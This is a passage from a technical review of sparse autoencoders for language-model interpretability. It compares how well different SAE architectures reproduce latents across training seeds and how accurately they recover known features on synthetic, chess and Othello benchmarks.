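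The classifier result is more persuasive than the subspace result. A subspace with 450 of 768 dimensions is not very specific, and we would expect SAEs trained on the same activations to share their main directions anyway.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane, and made each activation by adding eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane much better than chance. SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore learn different individual features that span the same space.

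But different directions within the plane can't fully explain that 25%. If an SAE had 20 latents pointing in random directions within one plane, at least one would be within 46 degrees of any given direction in that plane more than 99% of the time, so nearly every latent would count as a match. Either many of the learned latents must have pointed partly out of the plane, or only a few pointed into it. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, random directions would rarely match, so a free choice of basis is a more plausible cause of instability in real SAEs than in this small example.

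Lim and colleagues found that isolated latents tended to be unstable, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that crowding makes features unstable. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary was the best single predictor that it would reappear, with higher similarity making reappearance more likely. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions. In the artificial data, the unstable features were crowded into a plane. Both results can be right, because having close neighbours is not the same as lying in a low-dimensional subspace, but the artificial data may not resemble real activations in the way that matters for stability.

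For unstable latents, the two interpretations overlap. If many sets of directions describe a region equally well, no set of features is uniquely correct there. The interpretations differ on whether the other SAE contains the information in an orphan such as the Supreme Court latent. It should, spread over several latents, if the SAEs only chose different bases, but it may not if each SAE finds only some of the possible features.

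Disagreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a model has no true features. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was 0.77. The SAEs had found the features, but their spare latents differed from run to run.

Song and colleagues go further and argue from a theorem that TopK SAEs can in principle learn a unique dictionary. It requires that no two sums of at most $k$ decoder vectors give the same activation, that the SAE reconstructs everything perfectly, and that the data cover enough combinations of features. The number of examples in the theorem is

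$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, this is more than $10^{360}$. Fewer examples might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly. It shows that having more latents than dimensions does not by itself rule out a unique answer.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, two runs will learn the same features if training reaches the best possible solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. When seeds disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which would mean that training gets stuck in different places. If so, a better training method might find a unique set of features. But if several dictionaries are equally good, no training method can find a unique set without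 a further assumption. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two cases.

The claim that no unique set of features exists is plausible for whole dictionaries but too strong for many individual latents. A direction is not arbitrary if it reappears in at least 91 of 95 new SAEs and probably would not do so if the language model were random. It may still be the wrong direction, because the sparsity penalty favors absorption under any seed. A latent for "short" that has absorbed part of "starts with S" could therefore reappear in every run.

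## Why some architectures repeat better across seeds than others

Most of the repeatability figures so far come from TopK SAEs, and other architectures give quite different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained five designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted stable and unstable latents with the same 95% and 5% cutoffs as before. (HierarchicalTopK is a TopK variant that learns to reconstruct at several values of $k$ at once.)

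| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU-L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU-L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

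ReLU-L1 has the worst reconstruction, but its latents repeat most consistently across seeds. At an L0 of about 60, it explains 6 percentage points less variance than TopK but has only about a thirtieth as many unstable latents. The ranking stayed the same when Gerasimov and colleagues made the similarity threshold stricter or looser.

They describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But poor reconstruction alone doesn't make an SAE repeatable. ReLU-L1 at an L0 of 91 and TopK at an L0 of 32 explain nearly the same variance, yet 76% of the ReLU-L1 latents are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK latents.

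Paulo and Belrose had seen the same pattern on GPT-2, where ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did. ReLU SAEs still shared more than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. The matching rule requires encoder vectors to agree as well as decoder vectors, so the advantage isn't limited to decoder directions.

TopK and BatchTopK repeat almost equally well across seeds, so Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the hard limit on the number of active latents, which both use, causes the instability. But both also lack a penalty on the size of the activations, and that could be the cause instead.

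### One signal, many sums

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan argue that the missing size penalty matters a great deal. In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few coordinates. These massive activations make other tokens attend to the tokens that have them. They also put most of the variance along a single direction (between 70% and 99.9% in the ten models they studied).

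Suppose an activation is a signal of size 10 along this dominant direction. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly with one latent that points the same way and has an activation of 10. It can also do so with two latents at 60 degrees on either side of the signal, each with an activation of 10, because each contributes 10 × cos 60° = 5 along the signal and their sideways parts cancel. The total activity is 10 for the single latent and 20 for the pair, so an L1 penalty is lower for the single latent. TopK doesn't penalize activity, so its loss is the same for both as long as $k$ is at least 2.

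The pair can also lie in any plane that contains the signal. If two SAEs use planes at right angles to each other, every latent in one pair has a cosine similarity of cos² 60° = 0.25 with every latent in the other. Both SAEs then reconstruct the signal perfectly but have no latents in common.

Real SAEs seem to do this with many more than two latents. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on a massive-activation token pointed at least slightly along the dominant direction. Latents with intermediate alignment, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, made up about 1% of each dictionary and matched a latent in another run at most 2.6% of the time. Some dictionaries also had a latent closely aligned with the direction, and those latents reappeared in every run.

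Tiles also look more important than they are. Researchers usually measure a latent's importance by switching it off and seeing how much worse the language model predicts text. If we switch off one latent of the pair, the signal shrinks from 10 to 5, and nothing cancels the other latent's sideways part of 8.7, which accounts for three quarters of the squared error. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each important latent in four models, predictions worsened by 88–100% as much as when they removed the whole latent.

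This is why the most important latents of TopK SAEs can be less repeatable than average ones, and why the result depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with another of the same latent's positive values, 83% of the top 50 latents on GPT-2 had a match in another run, up from about 6% with the usual method. On Pythia-1.4B, only 28% had a match even with this replacement, so the choice of measure doesn't account for all of the instability.

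### Adding a size penalty to TopK

To test their explanation, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the loss of a TopK SAE on GPT-2 and trained five seeds at each of four strengths. The share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run rose from 6.4% at strength 0 to 14.8% at 0.03, 52.1% at 0.1 and 94.9% at 0.3. L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%.

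This is strong evidence that the missing size penalty caused the problem, because everything else about the SAEs stayed the same. But the penalty didn't replace the tiles with one aligned latent, as the example would suggest. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now had a match, compared with 3% before. Under an L1 penalty, one of the possible sums usually has a lower penalty than the others, which pushes different runs toward the same sum even when it isn't the simplest.

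Another fix was to initialize one latent along the dominant direction and then train as usual. In a GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, this raised the matched share of the top 50 from 5.5% to 68% and reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one. It also increased the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 14.9% to 16.5%, so the tiles had been explaining some of that variance.

Delisle and Tan then compared five architectures on eight language models. The table shows how many of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run:

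| Language model | Variance along the dominant direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 6% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 99% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
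| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9% | 10% | 15% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 81% | 73% | 76% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

The effect of architecture on the top latents depends heavily on the language model. The choice between TopK and ReLU-L1 makes a difference of 94 percentage points on GPT-2 and 5 on Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception because it has a strong dominant direction but fairly repeatable latents. Its massive activations occur almost only at the start-of-text marker, so the tiles fire there and hardly anywhere else.

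Gated SAEs repeat inconsistently across seeds. Their L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it gives no gradient to the parameters that set only the strength of an activation. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on activation strength raised the share of features matched across seeds from 11% to as much as 98%. With a penalty of 0.1, the share was 89% when the extra gradient updated only the strength parameters, but 10% when it updated only the shared encoder.

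The strength of the gate penalty also matters. On Pythia-6.9B, raising its coefficient from 7 to 8 increased the matched share of the top 50 from 15% to 77%. Slightly different tuning would have moved the Gated SAE to a different part of the table.

### The rest of the dictionary

The top 50 latents are a tiny part of a dictionary with thousands. Averaged over all latents that fire regularly, the differences between architectures are smaller but more consistent. These are the shares with a match in another run, from the same SAEs:

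| Language model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 56% | 56% | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 43% | 43% | 41% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 71% | 68% | 69% | 80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 62% | 62% | 59% | 84% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 67% | 65% | 61% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 45% | 45% | 46% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 60% | 61% | 57% | 71% |
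| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 62% | 61% | 56% | 72% |

ReLU-L1 repeats best across seeds on every model, and no other architecture is consistently ahead of the rest. (The low Gated figure on Qwen-2.5-7B includes one seed whose training failed.) L0 varied between 49 and 74 for the ReLU-L1 SAEs, so Delisle and Tan reran the comparison of TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU-L1 with five seeds and more closely matched L0. ReLU-L1 again came first on all eight models, 14 to 29 points ahead of TopK.

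The dominant direction doesn't explain ReLU-L1's lead over TopK. Delisle and Tan removed it from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. For TopK SAEs on the affected models, the matched share of the top 50 rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. But in the repeated comparison, removing the direction hardly changed the average over whole dictionaries, which went from 57% to 58% for TopK and from 77% to 80% for ReLU-L1.

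A likely reason is that the argument about sums applies to ordinary activations too. When decoder vectors overlap, several combinations can reconstruct an activation about equally well, and the L1 penalty makes training favor one of them. An experiment on Pythia-1.4B supports this. Adding an L1 penalty of strength 1 to TopK raised the matched share of the whole dictionary from 63% to 79%, while L0 barely changed and the error outside the dominant direction increased by about 3%.

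Raising the penalty to 10 increased the share to 93%, but only 8 latents fired on a typical token and more than half of the remaining variance was unexplained. A penalty that works in one training recipe also may not work in another. A penalty of 0.3 worked well in the main GPT-2 experiment, but it left the SAE with almost no active latents in another GPT-2 experiment that used clipped gradients.

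All of these SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only 5 million distinct tokens, each used about 16 times. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens and about 21 latents per dimension, and they also found ReLU-L1 much more repeatable. Their TopK SAEs explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, whereas Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6% with a smaller dictionary. The dominant direction was therefore probably much weaker in Gerasimov and colleagues' activations, which is further evidence that ReLU-L1's lead doesn't depend on that direction.

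Removing the direction has benefits besides repeatability. The error on the remaining variance fell in every model, by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% on the others. It also changes how we should read explained variance. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that part almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is roughly

$$\frac{1-\text{explained variance}}{1-w}$$

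On GPT-2, the SAE left 0.44% of the total variance unexplained. Since 3.15% of the total lay outside the dominant direction, the SAE missed about 14% of the variance there. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Researchers who already have a TopK SAE can leave out the partly aligned latents when they rank latents by importance. This made the top 50 latents about as repeatable as retraining did. Delisle and Tan also tried to switch a verb between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. On Pythia-1.4B, the edits never worked with the original ranking and worked 32% of the time with the filtered one.

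### A ranking in the opposite order

Song and colleagues found the reverse. They trained seven architectures with several seeds each and measured the average similarity of one-to-one pairs of latents:

| Architecture | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
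| ReLU-L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

There is also a theoretical reason to expect TopK to do well, since its fixed number of active latents is one of the conditions in a uniqueness theorem. In a small artificial test with 16 true features, TopK's decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for ReLU-L1. But every input in that test contained exactly three features and TopK used exactly three latents, and such an exact match isn't possible with a language model's activations.

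Dead latents probably explain most of the conflict on real models. A latent that never fires stays close to its random starting direction, so it has no counterpart in another run. Song and colleagues include dead latents in their averages, and report that TopK and Gated SAEs had fewer of them than ReLU-L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. If 40% of an SAE's latents are dead and match at 0.1, while the rest match at 0.8, the average is 0.52. Delisle and Tan average over latents that fire regularly, so dead latents don't lower their figures.

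Gerasimov and colleagues count every latent, but only 0.3% of their ReLU-L1 latents were unstable at an L0 of 62. Dead latents with different random starting points would be unstable, so these SAEs must have had almost none. The researchers trained them with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents.

Results on an image model support the same explanation. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and measured the average similarity of one-to-one pairs, much as Song and colleagues did. None of its ReLU-L1, TopK or JumpReLU SAEs had dead latents. ReLU-L1 scored 0.71 and the other two scored 0.54, so ReLU-L1 can come first on this measure too.

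Song and colleagues compared each architecture at its most consistent setting, so their comparison doesn't match the architectures on L0 or reconstruction. For ReLU-L1 on Pythia-160M, that setting was the strongest of six penalties, and for TopK it was the smallest $k$.

The evidence favours ReLU-L1 as the most repeatable of these designs when nearly all of its latents are alive, but it can come last when many are dead. JumpReLU is also sensitive to dead latents, scoring 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B. It is hard to rank because studies use different training methods. Gerasimov and colleagues used learned thresholds and found it more repeatable than TopK, while Delisle and Tan reset the thresholds from the data at intervals and found it about as repeatable as TopK.

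### Dictionaries built to repeat

Several groups have designed SAEs to give the same latents under every seed. Fel and colleagues require each decoder vector in their archetypal SAE to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to one. Using all the activations would take too much computation, so they group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each vector move a small distance away from such an average.

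On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability and explained 89.3% of the variance, nearly as much as TopK at 89.5%. It was also more accurate than TopK (about 0.94 compared with 0.81) on a test where the researchers knew which objects each image contained.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the high stability to a shared starting point. Fel and colleagues' published code makes this plausible, because it initializes the weights so that each latent starts at its own cluster centre, and the centres then stay fixed. If all runs use the same clusters, changing the seed doesn't change where the decoder vectors start. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would be a fairer test. This objection doesn't affect the object-recognition result, which doesn't depend on agreement between runs.

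Archetypal dictionaries have other drawbacks. Training them requires clustering the whole data set first, and the resulting decoder vectors are much more like one another. Their stable rank, a measure of how many directions a dictionary uses, was 5.9, compared with 142 for TopK. About 17% of the dictionary's total squared length therefore lies along one direction, which makes any two such dictionaries look somewhat similar even if their latents don't correspond.

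*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka idea. A Matryoshka SAE has only a few prefixes, so latents between the same two cutoffs can swap places freely. In an ordered SAE, a prefix can end after any latent. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the data have a unique sparse dictionary and the true features differ in frequency, the best possible ordered SAE recovers those features in order from most to least common.

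On artificial data with 100 true features, the ordered SAE's average similarity to the true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for TopK and 0.50 for a Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes. Agreement between seeds rose less, from 0.57 for TopK to 0.66 for the ordered SAE. This experiment used a schedule that froze latents one at a time, which Wang and colleagues did not use on language models.

On Gemma-2-2B, only the earliest latents in ordered SAEs were more repeatable across seeds than those in Matryoshka SAEs. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, this advantage disappeared somewhere between the 1,024th and the 2,048th, and average repeatability over the whole dictionary was lower. Reconstruction was also slightly worse. An ordered SAE might still suit someone who only wants the few hundred most general latents.

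Brzozowski and Chung instead tie each latent's encoder to its decoder. Suppose a latent with encoder vector $w$ and decoder vector $d$ has to reconstruct the activation $\alpha d$ alone. It needs to fire with strength $\alpha$, which (without a bias) requires $w \cdot \alpha d = \alpha$, or

$$w \cdot d = 1$$

In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a value near 1 and many others have one near 0. Aligned training forces this value to be exactly 1 for every latent. The method works with ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK and adds no settings to tune. It reduced dead latents to nearly zero, improved reconstruction and made decoder vectors more similar between seeds on Gemma-2-2B. Some of the gain in similarity may come from having fewer dead latents, since the similarity measure averages over the whole dictionary.

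The benefit didn't extend to every benchmark. On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, standard training was slightly better at removing spurious correlations (SCR) up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was better above that.

A cruder approach is to penalize large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the squared weights to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents with a strict match in another run rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k=40$, only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents stayed alive with the penalty, so the number of matched latents rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

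The paper suggests that a smaller dictionary without the penalty might learn similar features. The unpenalized baseline also matched unusually poorly across seeds. Even under a looser rule that compares only decoder vectors, fewer than 10% of its latents had a match, compared with the 64% that Lim and colleagues found on the same layer of the same model at $k=64$.

The penalty seemed to make the surviving latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Steering succeeded in 13% of attempts with the penalty, up from 6% without it. But the comparison leaves out the 115 of 300 penalized latents that had no valid description. If we count those as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8%.

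Finding the repeatable latents may be easier than making all latents repeatable. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to identify them from six statistics of a single TopK SAE, such as how often a latent fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Given a random pair of latents, one repeatable and one not, the classifier ranked the repeatable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone.

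A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. On GPT-2, it was 77% accurate when Lim and colleagues first rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, but worse than chance when they didn't. A researcher who can do only one training run can use the method to avoid many latents that another seed would not reproduce, though it doesn't improve the dictionary itself.

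### How much of the dictionary a new seed replaces

Going by Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2, a new seed replaces about 53% of the regularly firing latents in a TopK SAE, but only 22% in a ReLU-L1 SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 34% and 20%. So how much the seed affects the features an SAE learns depends partly on the architecture. Averaging the two GPT-2 figures would give a seed effect of 38%, which describes neither design. A study that attributes one share of the variation to architecture and another to seed will have this problem whenever its architectures differ this much in repeatability.

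Hyperparameters also affect repeatability across seeds. Raising $k$ makes TopK less repeatable, and a small change to the gate penalty can make a Gated SAE's most important latents look mostly random or mostly reproducible. ReLU-L1 may rank first or last in repeatability depending on whether the training recipe revives dead latents.

This gives researchers a reason to consider repeatability when choosing an architecture, but not to choose the most repeatable one automatically. Repeatable latents can still be the wrong ones, and ReLU-L1 had the highest absorption in SAEBench. The penalized TopK SAEs look like a better compromise because they gained much of ReLU-L1's repeatability with little loss in reconstruction quality. So far, the evidence for them comes from small dictionaries on two language models, one of which was tested with only two seeds.

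## Whether different architectures learn different features

Two architectures can favor the same features even if their latents differ in how well they repeat across seeds. This is easiest to check with artificial data, because the researchers choose the features.

### Sixteen thousand known directions

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses activations generated from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Many earlier artificial tests had fewer than ten features.

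To make one activation, their program first draws which features are active. The most common feature is active in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, and some features tend to occur together. The program then enforces a hierarchy on about two thirds of the features, which are arranged in 128 trees where every parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one sibling can be active at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Finally, the program multiplies each active feature's direction by a random strength and adds the results. About 34 features are active in a typical sample.

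Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these activations, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They compared ReLU-L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and a newer design called Matching Pursuit, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds each. A controller adjusted the sparsity penalties of ReLU-L1 and JumpReLU during training to reach the target L0.

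Matching Pursuit, which has no separate encoder, picks the latent whose decoder vector best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left until it has made $k$ picks.

The first of the benchmark's two main measures is how well the directions match. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature, and the score is the average similarity of the pairs:

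$$\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j} |w_j \cdot d_{m(j)}|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ and $d_{m(j)}$ is the direction of the true feature paired with it.

The other measure, firing accuracy, treats each latent as a detector for the true feature with the closest direction and averages the F1 scores. A latent that fires on 80 of the 100 samples containing its feature, and on 20 samples without it, scores 0.8. A latent can score well on direction but badly on firing, as happens to a general latent when more specific latents absorb some of its cases.

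Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark's online documentation, gives the averages and standard deviations over the five seeds:

| Architecture | Direction match, L0 25 | Direction match, L0 20 | Firing accuracy, L0 25 | Firing accuracy, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.793 ± 0.001 | 0.746 ± 0.002 | 0.879 ± 0.002 | 0.860 ± 0.002 | 77.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 ± <0.001 | 0.753 ± 0.001 | 0.732 ± 0.001 | 0.818 ± 0.001 | 79.2% |
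| JumpReLU | 0.753 ± 0.001 | 0.743 ± 0.002 | 0.732 ± 0.003 | 0.824 ± 0.004 | 79.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.693 ± 0.003 | 0.675 ± 0.003 | 0.446 ± 0.004 | 0.444 ± 0.002 | 83.5% |
| ReLU-L1 | 0.604 ± 0.001 | 0.583 ± 0.002 | 0.556 ± 0.002 | 0.578 ± 0.001 | 76.5% |

At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka recovers the true features best but explains less variance than every other architecture except ReLU-L1. Matching Pursuit explains the most variance and has the worst firing accuracy. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal on every measure.

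Matryoshka beats BatchTopK by 0.147 in firing accuracy but by only 0.035 in direction match. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the nested loss affects when latents fire more than it affects their directions. We would expect this from a design that reduces absorption.

Matryoshka's lead in direction match is gone at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK is slightly ahead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to dead latents. Their new auxiliary loss, which revives dead latents separately in each prefix, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

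All five designs match the true directions less well at an L0 of 20 than at 25. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that latents mix features when L0 is too low. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU latents fire much more accurately at 20 than at 25, even though about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active in a typical sample. Decode Research attributes this to absorption. A likely mechanism is that absorption keeps some general latents off when their features are present, so an SAE that has to use 25 latents activates others that shouldn't fire.

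### Architecture, L0 and seed compared

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate variance shares for these two values of L0. The L0 column below includes cases in which the effect of L0 depends on the architecture:

| Measure | Architectures | Architecture's share | L0's share | Seed's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction match | All five | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Firing accuracy | All five | 97% | 3% | <0.1% |
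| Direction match | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU | 28% | 71% | 0.5% |
| Firing accuracy | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU | 58% | 41% | 0.2% |

Across all five architectures, the choice of architecture accounts for nearly all of the variation, mostly because ReLU-L1 and Matching Pursuit perform so badly. Among the three strongest, changing L0 from 25 to 20 affects direction match more than the choice of architecture does. Most published comparisons cover a much wider range of L0.

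The seed hardly affects either measure, whereas it had a 41% share in the 2019 study of image models. But both measures are averages over thousands of latents, so two BatchTopK SAEs can both score 0.757 even if they found different subsets of the 16,384 features.

### Why good reconstruction can mislead

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features have to overlap more. As the overlap grew, most designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more. Its latents also matched the features' directions less closely and fired less accurately. When features overlap heavily, some decoder vector will usually fit the leftover activation by chance, so Matching Pursuit's search for the best fit can reduce the error by using latents whose features aren't present.

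The best SAE detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression trained with the correct labels. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that a linear classifier could use. The comparison somewhat favors logistic regression, because the SAEs had no labels and had to reconstruct the rarer features too.

The benchmark may also suit Matryoshka unusually well. The benchmark's features form trees, which nested prefixes are meant to handle, and the first prefix has 128 latents, the same as the number of trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also developed the new auxiliary loss while working with these data. Matryoshka generally stayed ahead when they varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees. One exception was when the strength of each feature varied a lot. ReLU-L1 then matched the true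 directions best, and they don't know why. Data with no hierarchy would be a more demanding test of Matryoshka's lead.

### Chess and Othello

Board games are a middle ground between artificial data and language, because the activations come from a real trained network but researchers know much of what the network should represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on a small chess model and more than 500 on an Othello model. Both models were trained only on lists of moves.

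Karvonen, Wright and colleagues proposed two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they took each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", found the latent that detected it best, and averaged these latents' F1 scores over all properties. For board reconstruction, they labeled each latent with the properties that were present at least 95% of the time when it was active. They then rebuilt each position from the labels of its active latents and calculated the F1 score of the reconstruction.

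| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, game model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained game model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The latents of a good SAE together contain most of the position, but many properties don't have their own latent. Both scores clearly separate trained models from random ones, unlike automated interpretability.

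The architectures were ReLU-L1 and Gated, each with and without P-annealing. P-annealing gave ReLU SAEs better coverage than a constant L1 penalty did, matching that of ordinary Gated SAEs. In chess, however, Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than P-annealed ReLU SAEs did. Similarly, SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on loss recovered and L0, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction.

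Matryoshka had no advantage on the chess model. Bussmann and colleagues found it did about as well as ReLU-L1, P-annealing, Gated and TopK up to an L0 of 150, where every design had its best scores, and slightly worse above that. They point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a lot. Another possible reason is that few of the scored features are special cases of others, so reducing absorption wouldn't help much. A knight on f3, for example, isn't a special case of any other property on the list of pieces and squares.

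Other designs differed a great deal on Othello. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight types of SAE, not including Matryoshka, with 8,192 latents each and an L0 between 184 and 260. Their F1 scores for board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. This gap is far too large to come from the differences in L0 alone, but it isn't purely an effect of architecture. Five of the SAEs came from the 2024 collection, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled activations.

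Cao and colleagues also note that Othello coverage can't exceed 0.667 in the scoring code, because the code masks out properties of empty squares but still includes them in the average. If the 0.52 in the table has the same ceiling, it considerably understates how much of the board the best SAE had found.

### From artificial data to language models

Two results on artificial data match those on language models. Matryoshka leads on the concept metrics that Karvonen and colleagues used in SAEBench, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU nearly tie.

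The sizes of the effects carry over less well between artificial data and language models. The standard deviation of firing accuracy between seeds was at most 0.004 in SynthSAEBench, while the standard deviation of 1-sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B was about 0.03. ReLU-L1 led on 1-sparse probing in SAEBench at high L0 but was far behind the other ordinary SAEs at detecting features in artificial data.

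Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an architecture that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions. This argument holds only where the artificial data are at least as easy as real activations. They calculate that their directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and more than trillions of features would in a large modern model. Matching Pursuit's problem gets worse as overlap increases, so it might do better on a large model than on this benchmark.

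They also had to guess how many features there are, how strongly they correlate and how deep the hierarchy goes. Results from other artificial data, such as the data *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used to audit metrics, depend on similar guesses.

### What an encoder assumes about geometry

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that different architectures should find different features because their encoders can isolate different shapes. In their framework, the nonlinearity of an encoder replaces the list of pre-activations $z$ with the nearest list in an allowed set $S$:

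$$f = \arg\min_{u \in S}\|u - z\|_2^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the list must also have at most $k$ positive numbers. JumpReLU combines the ReLU rule with an on-off switch for each latent. These rules determine each latent's receptive field, which is Hindupur and colleagues' term for the region of activation space in which the latent fires.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum is above a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line through the origin. A latent with its boundary at 2 can fire only on the concept at 3. But the concept at 1 is not linearly separable from the others, because any latent that fires on it also fires on the concept at 0 or the one at 3.

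Whether a TopK latent fires depends on the pre-activations of all the other latents. TopK latents have more flexible receptive fields and can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which is a poor fit if some concepts occupy many more dimensions than others.

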